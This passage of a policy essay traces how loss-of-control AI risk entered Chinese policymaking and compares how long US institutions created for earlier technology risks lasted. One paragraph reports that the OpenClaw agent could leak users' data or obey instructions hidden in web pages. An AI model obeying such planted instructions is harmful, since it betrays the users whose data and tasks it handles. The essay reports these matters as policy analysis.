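The European rules have acquired some defenders, contrary to the prediction for inside access. In November 2026 three non-profits, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking them to enforce the rules fully. Axel Voss, a member of von der Leyen's own party, has also criticised the Commission's enforcement as too weak (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The mission has not drifted so far, since the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern loss of control. The larger risk is that a small staff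 cannot check what developers tell it. The November letter pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including those about the computing power that determines which models the rules cover.

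## China: scientists, advisers and the Party leadership

Researchers can trace how general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act because the EU published successive versions of the text. It is much harder to tell who first raised catastrophic AI risk with China's leaders, who publish their decisions and summaries of their speeches but seldom the advice behind them. Chinese scientists warned publicly about the risk years before the leadership did. By July 2026 Xi Jinping himself was speaking about loss of control over AI, but the binding rules for Chinese developers still dealt mainly with other dangers.

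### Wang's six models

In *Changing Models of China's Policy Agenda Setting* (2008), Wang Shaoguang expanded the three routes of Cobb, Ross and Ross to six. The routes differ in who raises an issue and how much the public takes part.

| Who raises the issue | Little public participation | Much public participation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers | Closed door | Mobilization |
| Advisers | Inside access | Reach-out |
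| Citizens | Outside access | Popular pressure |

In the closed-door model, top leaders raise an issue and settle it among themselves. In 1988, for example, the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, decided after a series of internal meetings to lift controls on most prices, and the announcement set off panic buying across the country. Mao Zedong used mobilization, in the same sense as in the 1976 account, for campaigns such as the Great Leap Forward.

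In what Wang calls inside access, advisers propose an idea and seek only the leaders' attention. In August 1950 a staff officer, Lei Yingfu, and his colleagues concluded that American troops would probably land at Inchon in Korea on 15 September. They were right, and their report had already led Mao to begin preparing for a longer war. Advisers who meet resistance sometimes go to the public instead, which Wang calls reach-out. In 2005 a study group under the State Council, China's cabinet, concluded that market-based medical reform had failed. Few people noticed until an official, Ge Yanfeng, repeated the conclusion to journalists, and the outcry helped push the government towards promising basic care for everyone.

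Outside access includes citizens writing to the leadership. Environmental groups wrote to oppose a dam project on the Nu River and also sought press coverage, and Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project in 2004. Popular pressure relies on large numbers of people. In 2003 Sun Zhigang, a young man who could not show the right identity papers, died after a beating in a Guangzhou detention centre. Newspaper reports and online anger followed, and within two months the government had abolished a detention system more than forty years old.

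Wang judged in 2008 that inside access had become normal practice, that popular pressure was frequent, and that the closed-door and mobilization models were largely obsolete. This judgement is probably out of date, because the Party under Xi has tightened control over newspapers, online debate and campaign groups. Nothing in the Chinese record on catastrophic AI risk resembles a popular campaign.

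The typology is still useful because it separates leaders who raise an issue privately from advisers who bring it to them, both of which Cobb, Ross and Ross (1976) count as inside access. In China's case, the main dispute is over which of these happened. Wang's outside access also describes ControlAI's private briefings of British legislators better than any of the three original routes does. But none of the six models includes foreigners, and much of the pressure on China's leaders to take up AI safety came through international meetings.

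### From scientists' warnings to the Politburo

The fullest account of the Chinese case is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Singer, Elmgren and Guest date concern about catastrophic risk among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, oversaw a set of AI principles that included safety and controllability. In 2021 a government advisory body under Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times.

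China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, mainly to stop AI from producing content that the Party considers harmful.

In May 2023 several Chinese experts, including Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. In October prominent Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in an open letter from Oxford calling for coordinated global action on AI safety. That month the Foreign Ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution for AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by MIRI, an American group that wants an international halt to superintelligence. Weeks later China signed the Bletchley declaration. Singer and colleagues think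 the Bletchley summit mattered mainly because the new British and American institutes gave Chinese experts an example to copy.

In July 2024 Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful "new species". "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. The same month, the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Party leadership set economic and social policy for five years, adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise and regulate AI safety.

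It is not clear which dangers the leaders had in mind. They listed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests they meant large-scale harm, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. However, a senior provincial official wrote in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that the goal required research on keeping large models controllable.

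The Politburo then held a study session on AI in April 2025, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Scholars lecture the leaders at these study sessions, and Wang counted 41 sessions between December 2002 and April 2007. The sessions give advisers direct access to the leadership, but the leaders choose the subject. The 2025 session therefore shows that the leaders wanted advice on AI, but not who prompted them to seek it.

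### The China AI Safety and Development Association

After the plenum, several groups competed to become China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claimed to represent a national body. For months, the government did not publicly choose one. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, the experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a network of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues point out that a network spared the government from choosing among the competing groups.

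Fu presented the association to foreigners, at its launch and in an English-language newspaper article, although its website does not list her. Yao is a prestigious scientist whom Xi has praised in a public letter, and he trains many of the students who go on to lead Chinese AI companies. Xue advises the State Council. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Xue, Yao and their co-authors warned of an irreversible loss of human control.

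Their association represents China abroad and may advise the government, but it does not test models. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, began with about £50 million a year. Some of the Chinese association's members test models, including for whether the models would help users make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

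The association's stated concern with catastrophe is stronger than that of several richer bodies. At the launch, it proposed warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had announced their own institutes weeks earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

### Persuasion or a seat at the table

The advisers may have persuaded the leadership, which would be inside access in Wang's sense. Their warnings came years before the plenum, and they had the connections to deliver them. Zeng also co-led a report that warned of risks to "even human survival", according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The report was for a forum run by the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, so an official body was at least willing to give the argument a platform.

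The other reading is that the leaders wanted a seat in international talks and found the experts useful for getting one, which would be closer to the closed-door model. The association appeared after other countries had founded institutes, and it is outward-facing. Singer and colleagues themselves think that government support came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gives an account from the Biden administration's side that fits this reading. In that account, Beijing at first gave American proposals for AI talks "a cold shoulder", then changed its approach when it realised that the world expected the two strongest powers to lead and that talking carried little risk.

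Both readings may be partly right. Advisers who feared loss of control could have won support by presenting safety as a condition for a seat in international talks. In that case, the advisers' access would have brought the issue to the leaders, but the leaders would stay committed only as long as the diplomatic benefit lasted.

The best test of whether the leadership is concerned about catastrophic risk is whether it accepts sacrifices at home, for example by making Chinese companies test models for such risks or by holding back a dangerous model. Speeches and delegates are weaker evidence, because a country that wanted only a seat in international talks could provide them too. It also matters whether leaders warn Chinese officials as often as they warn foreign audiences. Memoirs or leaked records could eventually settle the question by showing who asked for which report.

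The change in American policy is a weaker test of Beijing's motives. The Trump administration turned away from AI safety in early 2025, yet Chinese attention to it rose, which is hard to explain if Beijing was only following foreign interest. But the American withdrawal also left a leadership role open, so a government that wanted influence would have had reason to pay more attention to safety.

### Binding rules and statements of intent

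The test of costs at home depends on which Chinese documents create duties for developers.

| Measure | Binding on developers? | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI regulation, 2023 | Yes | Security assessments, mainly for politically sensitive content |
| Regulation on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026 | Yes | Chatbots that imitate people, with stricter protection for children |
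| Amended Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | No | Promises of state support for AI, ethics guidelines and risk monitoring |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | No | Instructions to officials on risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024 | No | Guidance on AI risks, including loss of control and misuse of open-source models |
| Pledges by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent | No | A Chinese version of the safety commitments made at the Seoul summit |

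The documents that bind developers mainly cover content and children, while those on catastrophic risk do not bind anyone outside government. The Cybersecurity Law is a statute, but legislators put its new article in a chapter on what the state will support and promote. The article adds no legal requirements for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. It may still matter later, because regulators can cite it as the legal basis for more specific rules, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

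The Five-Year Plan, which sets domestic policy for 2026 to 2030, is written mainly for a Chinese audience, so it offers some evidence of the leadership's motives. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds that its wording on risk closely follows Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, so his instructions reached the bureaucracy. But the only risks the planners named were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. They also returned repeatedly to AI's effect on jobs and called for "exploring pathways" to artificial general intelligence. A leadership that feared extinction would probably have been more specific, although planners may prefer general wording in a document that has to last five years.

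The governance framework has gone furthest in naming catastrophic dangers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the second version, released in September 2025, about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. The regulator's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025), presents the first version as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative. Officially, then, this domestic guidance began as an extension of foreign policy. A third version followed in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington.

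The advisers may be gaining domestic influence through standards. TC260, the committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards, set up a dedicated working group on 20 March 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The group's chairman, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its vice-chairmen comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Both institutions belong to the association launched in Paris, so some of the bodies that represented China abroad now help write its domestic standards. The other vice-chairmen come from the cyber emergency team, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre, and they may give more weight to conventional security.

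At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. The priorities published in April include the safety of AI agents and general safeguards but do not name weapons or loss of control. The academy's own test programme was more explicit, adding deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February, though the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. The programme publishes results without naming companies, so a poor score has little consequence for the developer.

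The public did become involved in one AI safety issue that spring. OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China, could leak users' data or obey instructions hidden in web pages. Several agencies issued warnings, and the Ministry of State Security's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" drew more than a million views on one social network. Officials led the discussion and told the public what to fear, so this was closer to mobilization than to popular pressure. The warnings concerned present-day security flaws, but standard-setters now treat agents as a priority, which could also help address loss of control.

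A comprehensive AI law would be the biggest change. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. Two groups of legal scholars have emphasised extreme risks in their latest proposals, and one wants developers to monitor for catastrophic crises caused by loss of control. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that a third group, at Nanjing University, proposed a short law of general principles. If a serious accident created an opening for legislation, China would already have proposals to work from.

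### Xi at the World AI Conference

Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). President Xi Jinping attended for the first time in July 2026 (Vaid, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, 2026). He asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026).

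In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular, though he had used the term in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that he used it in the same sense as Western safety researchers. In Chinese policy, control can refer to political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology, and an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had treated control as a matter of preserving human judgement and power.

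Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, suggests that Chinese officials saw catastrophic risk as distant while Chinese models lagged behind, and began to take it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. This explanation depends on neither persuasion nor status. It is plausible, because a government has more reason to fear a dangerous model when its own companies might build it first. But Lu also thinks that Chinese leaders want to reassure foreign customers, and leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

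Xi renewed his support for open-source AI in the same speech. Once a developer releases a model for download, nobody can recall it or stop a user from removing its safeguards. Restricting such releases would improve safety, but it would require one of the biggest sacrifices of any safety measure available to China. China has since introduced export controls on AI, but Concordia AI concluded in October that they did not mean the end of open releases. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If such rules covered weapons and loss of control, they would be the strongest evidence yet that the leadership's concern is genuine.

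### Talks with the United States

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

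Chinese specialists published their own proposals around the time of the visit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought broad cooperation was unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate during incidents, partly because one side might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept safety rules that the United States defined alone.

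In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. China's earlier reluctance supports some of this scepticism. By late 2026, however, Xi was asking for more cooperation than Trump would accept. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted limits on the industry (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), but the two agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) describes much the same division in Shenzhen in November. Xi's requests are weak evidence of his intentions, since he risked little by asking for rules that Trump was likely to refuse.

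After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### The durability test

The association has no known statute, cannot compel companies to act, and had no visible budget of its own in mid-2025. It could disappear without a formal closure if its members stopped using the name. Its main protection is its founders' personal standing, so it may depend on a few senior people keeping the leadership's favour.

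The standards working group is more secure institutionally because it belongs to an established committee and its leaders come from permanent state institutions. Regulators can also make a standard binding by citing it in a rule. The Five-Year Plan gives officials a reason to continue risk monitoring until 2030, but its instruction is broad enough that they could focus on deepfakes and privacy rather than catastrophic risks.

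Xi has led the Party since 2012, so no Chinese institution has been tested by a change of leadership. In a one-party state, a body is more likely to lose influence when the same leaders change their priorities than when an election replaces them. AI policy has already shifted in this way. By 2023 officials had moderated their emphasis on controlling content to encourage innovation, and economic growth remains the first priority. The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, while its English name reverses the order, so its founders may have prepared for that pressure from the start.

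China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai during the July conference. The organization is based on an international agreement, which makes it harder to dissolve. But Xi presented it mainly as a way to spread AI's benefits to developing countries, so it may last without doing much about catastrophic risk.

The dialogue with Washington has the least institutional support. The Asia Society argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and act on the results, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process". The Chinese association does not test models, and its American counterpart, CAISI, has no power over developers. A new US president also usually replaces the senior officials who would run the talks.

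## Earlier technology risks raised by experts and officials

Researchers who look to earlier technologies for lessons about AI already draw heavily on nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so. Genetic engineering, asteroid impacts, nuclear power and pandemics are useful cases in the United States because experts or officials took up each danger before there was a large public campaign about it.

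### How old cases can mislead

A list of well-known precedents will contain too many successes, because institutions that last leave archives and staff who write histories, while those that close in their second year leave little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts persuaded governments to found 20 bodies and that 5 of them, or 25 per cent, lasted thirty years. If historians remember 4 of the 5 survivors but only 3 of the 15 that closed, a reader will find that 4 out of 7 lasted, or 57 per cent.

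Bodies that governments nearly founded are even easier to miss. Hatz found that writers on AI do study failures, above all the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear materials under an international organisation. But the superpowers' quarrel over that plan was memorable, whereas a small office that closes without press coverage, as an AI institute might, seldom gets a case study. Hatz defends the nuclear analogy as a source of concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas even where the technologies differ. That defence is fair, but estimating how long institutions last requires cases chosen without regard to how they ended.

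Whether an institution counts as lasting also depends on when it is assessed. The White House pandemic office had a working staff in December 2024, nobody in July 2025 and one official a year later. The government's committee on genetic engineering was still in place in 2018, after 44 years, but was gone by 2019. The four American cases can therefore show how an institution survives or fails, but not how often this happens. Estimating the frequency would require statistics on public bodies in general.

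### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1973, some of the researchers who had just learned to do this feared that a bacterium carrying, for example, tumour virus genes might escape and infect people. They wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which appointed a panel under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the panel recommended postponing certain experiments and holding an international conference on the risks. It also recommended that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, set up an advisory committee to write guidelines.

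The panel's letter calling for a pause in some recombinant DNA research appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The request had no legal force. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes protests from many scientists but reports that everyone observed the pause. NIH created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most research should resume under safeguards. The committee held its first meeting immediately afterwards. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that sorted experiments by hazard, required more secure laboratories for the riskier ones and prohibited a few.

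The recombinant DNA case was one of inside access, because government-funded researchers raised the danger, mainly with other researchers and NIH. NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* attributes the committee to "public concerns" about safety, but the order of events in a National Academies chronology suggests otherwise. The academy's panel asked for the committee in July 1974 and NIH created it in October. The loudest public dispute began in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. Protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" at an academy meeting in Washington in March 1977.

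Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over a few years, and many people thought a law was inevitable. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission for biology like the one that regulated atomic energy. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) attributes the bill's death in a House committee partly to animosity between the committee's chair and the chair of the subcommittee shaping it. In New York, Governor Hugh Carey vetoed a restrictive state bill after furious lobbying by biologists. The case for a law had also weakened, because specialists at a workshop in June 1977 concluded that the weakened bacteria most laboratories used were very unlikely to start an epidemic. If the two chairs had got on better, Congress might still have created a regulator for genetic engineering, and historians might now cite the case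 as evidence that scientists' warnings lead to laws.

### Why the NIH rules held without a law

The usual explanation is that NIH controlled the money. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grants, and NIH later extended the rules to all recombinant DNA work at any institution it funded for such research, including experiments that others paid for. NIH withdrew part of Martin Cline's funding after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval from his university, the University of California, Los Angeles.

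Grant conditions cannot fully explain why scientists complied, though. Scientists observed the 1974 pause almost two years before there were any guidelines to attach to a grant, and many of them worked in countries where NIH funded little research. Private companies had no grants to lose. In July 1976, Senators Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to make sure that companies followed the guidelines too. No national law ever required this, yet the large drug companies mostly complied. Eli Lilly asked the committee's permission before it grew insulin-producing bacteria in volumes above the guidelines' limit.

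Companies had other reasons to follow the guidelines. Some towns, including Cambridge, made them binding on everyone within their borders, and a company that hoped to sell a drug would eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The threat of a stricter law probably helped as well. Companies kept complying after the bills died, which suggests that the threat was not their main reason. But NIH relaxed the rules from January 1979, just as the threat was fading, and this made them easier to follow, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

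No government agency funds the training of frontier AI models as NIH funded biology, so the relevant precedent for AI is the biotechnology companies, which followed voluntary rules. Those rules were soon relaxed, and the danger turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared. It is unknown whether the companies would have followed burdensome rules for twenty years.

Morgan's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* describes how the committee's original charter no longer fitted the technology, while other agencies were starting to regulate the experiments. The committee turned to gene therapy, the use of altered genes to treat patients. In 1997 NIH took away its power to approve those trials, which left the decision to the FDA, and in 2019 NIH replaced it with a committee that advised on new biotechnologies in general.

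The committee was weak on the durability test at its founding because it rested on an administrative decision, had no budget outside NIH's, and could compel compliance only through grants. It nonetheless survived seven changes of president. Its mission drifted, but largely because the original danger had shrunk. The laboratory safety guidelines it wrote remained in force after the committee ended.

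### Asteroid impact

In 1992, astronomers convened by NASA at Congress's request proposed a network of telescopes to find asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. The proposal had little political support and received little money. In July 1994, fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter over the course of a week and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. That same week, a House committee asked NASA to plan a catalogue of large objects whose orbits pass near the Earth.

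The comet was a focusing event that hurt nobody but made visible a risk that had been an abstract calculation. Because the astronomers had already written their plan, they could act before the policy window closed. They relied on inside access, with specialists advising NASA and congressional committees and almost no campaigning.

In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and by 2011 it had done so. In 2005 Congress set a harder target by law, requiring NASA to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA missed that target and has still found fewer than half. The law kept the search among NASA's duties, but NASA did not have enough money to complete it.

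NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, three years after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. In 2022 Congress wrote the office into law, and NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by hitting it with a spacecraft. The next large step is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that could launch as soon as autumn 2027, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense*. The same article describes the alarm in early 2025 over asteroid 2024 YR4, which for a few weeks had a small chance of striking the Earth in December 2032. Later observations ruled that out. Such scares are fairly common with newly discovered objects, and they remind legislators of the programme without harming it.

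The office's funding has held up well. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) proposed cutting planetary science by almost a third, from $2,764.3 million in 2024 to $1,891.3 million, but raising planetary defense slightly, from $296.7 million to $304.2 million. Congress rejected the wider cuts, and the White House proposed many of them again for 2027, according to the Space.com article *Deja vu*. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reports that a congressional committee has since allotted NEO Surveyor $283.7 million for 2027 to keep its launch on schedule.

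These totals make the office look better funded than it is, because the telescope accounted for $266.3 million of the $304.2 million, leaving $37.9 million for everything else. NASA planned to reduce the whole programme to $81 million in 2028, when most of the spending on the telescope would be over. Even so, planetary defense does well on the durability test because it has a statute and a budget line, has survived three changes of president since 2016, and still works on the original risk. The office has no power to compel anyone, but it doesn't need any. Nobody owns asteroids or earns money from their approach, so it has never faced an industry that wanted it to do less.

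### Nuclear power

Nobody had to bring nuclear safety to the American government's attention, because the government owned the technology. A 1946 act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and a 1954 act opened nuclear power to private companies. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the 1954 act gave the AEC three roles: to continue the weapons programme, to promote private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards.

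The AEC's job of promoting nuclear power soon conflicted with its job of protecting the public. In 1956 it allowed a company to start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its own safety committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, doubted that the company had shown the design to be safe. The AEC did not publish the committee's doubts. In 1957 Congress established the committee in law and required the AEC to make the committee's reports on reactor applications public.

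While crowds marched against nuclear weapons tests, reactor safety mostly concerned specialists. That changed in the 1960s, when a growing number of critics attacked the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor design, plant siting and the environment. According to the NRC, the attacks were so strong by 1974 that Congress decided to abolish the AEC, and supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed on separating promotion from regulation. Critics wanted a stricter regulator, while many supporters wanted an agency free to concentrate on energy research after the 1973 oil embargo.

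President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission*, the official history of the split (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC took over regulation. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the rest and in 1977 became part of what is now the Department of Energy. Officials had put nuclear safety on the agenda, but outside pressure produced the institution that lasted, so inside access explains only part of this case.

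For the next fifty years, the NRC looked like a model of a lasting institution. It was created by statute, it recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without its licence. The president appoints its five members to staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

Since 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept nearly all of its formal structure but lost much of its independence. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set short deadlines for licensing. The next month he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which quotes Hanson as saying he was fired "without cause". WBHM's *President Trump fires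 a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* quotes a White House spokeswoman's reply that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". According to Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, the White House now reviews all the commission's draft rules, the Department of Energy has taken over some of its authority, and Trump has replaced its chair.

New rules have followed quickly. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. In October 2026 the NRC completed a rule that lets applicants rely on earlier approvals of a reactor design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's task of promoting nuclear power, so the promoter's judgement now counts as evidence in the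 regulator's review. In November the commission narrowed the work of the advisory committee that Congress had strengthened in 1957. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on novel designs and the issues that matter most for safety.

There are reasonable arguments for the changes. The executive order faulted the NRC for approving hardly any new reactors in decades, and slow regulation can do harm if it keeps coal plants running longer. The advisory committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed its narrower role. The shift also predates Trump's order, since a law President Biden signed in 2024 told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The rule changes will not necessarily make reactors less safe.

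Staffing is the more worrying sign. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). That is a large loss for an agency that had fewer than 3,000 people, and its workload was growing. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the executive order told the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress abolished the AEC largely because it both encouraged and policed the industry. The NRC therefore passes four parts of the durability test (law, powers, budget and survival) but is weakening on the fifth.

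### Pandemic preparedness

Pandemic planning is the closest of the four cases to top-down mobilization. Health officials had warned about influenza for years, and a strain of bird flu was killing people in South-East Asia. In the summer of 2005 President George W. Bush read a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic, and on 1 November he presented a national strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Congress approved about half of that in December. Through the plan, Bush also asked states, companies and families to prepare.

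The parts of that effort that Congress placed in permanent departments did fairly well. A 2006 law, for example, created an agency in the health department to fund vaccines and drugs against such threats, and the agency funded several of the Covid vaccines fourteen years later. The small White House teams meant to coordinate everyone else were much less stable. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, President Obama's staff set up a directorate for global health security in the National Security Council. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, dissolved it in May 2018 and moved its remaining staff into other units. Officials defended this as a merger that kept the work going, and critics blamed the change when Covid arrived less than two years later. Biden restored the directorate in 2021.

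Congress then tried to make the arrangement permanent. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 established the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the Executive Office of the President. The president appoints its director, whose main function under the U.S. Code section *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* is to advise and coordinate. The office could not give orders to health agencies or companies.

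The office opened in 2023 and grew to between 15 and just over 20 people, by different counts. Time reported that more than half of the office's 18 staff were leaving as Biden's term ended in January 2025. One of the office's former leaders wrote in Think Global Health that six remained for the new administration and that all had gone by the end of June. Most of the staff had arrived under Biden and left when he did, so the office emptied without Trump needing to ask Congress to repeal the law.

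Sources disagree about who ran the office in those months. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* names Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert who resigned in July 2025. The Think Global Health article says that Parker never held the post and worked for the National Security Council instead. The second account is more likely to be right, given its author's position. Either way, the office and the council's biosecurity team were both empty that summer.

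In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House appointed Sara Brenner, a former FDA official, to lead the pandemic office. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together, so the administration's position is that the work continued without the office. But a 2025 executive order on risky pathogen research set deadlines of up to 180 days for new guidelines, and officials had not released them more than a year later, which is some evidence against that position. A former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible. On 30 November the administration made Brenner acting head of the FDA, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), and it is unclear who leads the pandemic office now.

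The office's legal basis is as strong as the NRC's, but its influence does not reliably survive a change of leadership, because a statute that requires a president to have an office cannot easily make the president want its advice.

### What separated the survivors

| Institution | Where it sat | Who needed its work | Organised opposition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH committee and guidelines | Research funder | Laboratories that wanted grants | Many biologists until the rules loosened | Committee replaced in 2019; the guidelines outlived it |
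| Planetary defense office | NASA | Astronomers and spacecraft builders | None | Working on the original risk |
| NRC | Independent commission | Owners and builders of reactors | Companies and politicians who find licensing too slow | Intact in law, with less independence |
| White House pandemic office | President's staff | The president | None of any size | Still in law, with almost no staff |

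The three longer-lived institutions differed from the pandemic office most clearly in that outsiders regularly needed something from them. Laboratories needed the regulator's consent to keep their grants, companies needed it to run their reactors, and NASA had contracts to honour and a catalogue to fill. The pandemic office produced advice, which its only recipient could decline. Legal form does not explain the difference in lifespan, since NIH's committee lasted 44 years without a statute and the pandemic office emptied in about two years with one. Opposition does not explain it either, since the pandemic office had no real enemies and the NRC had many.

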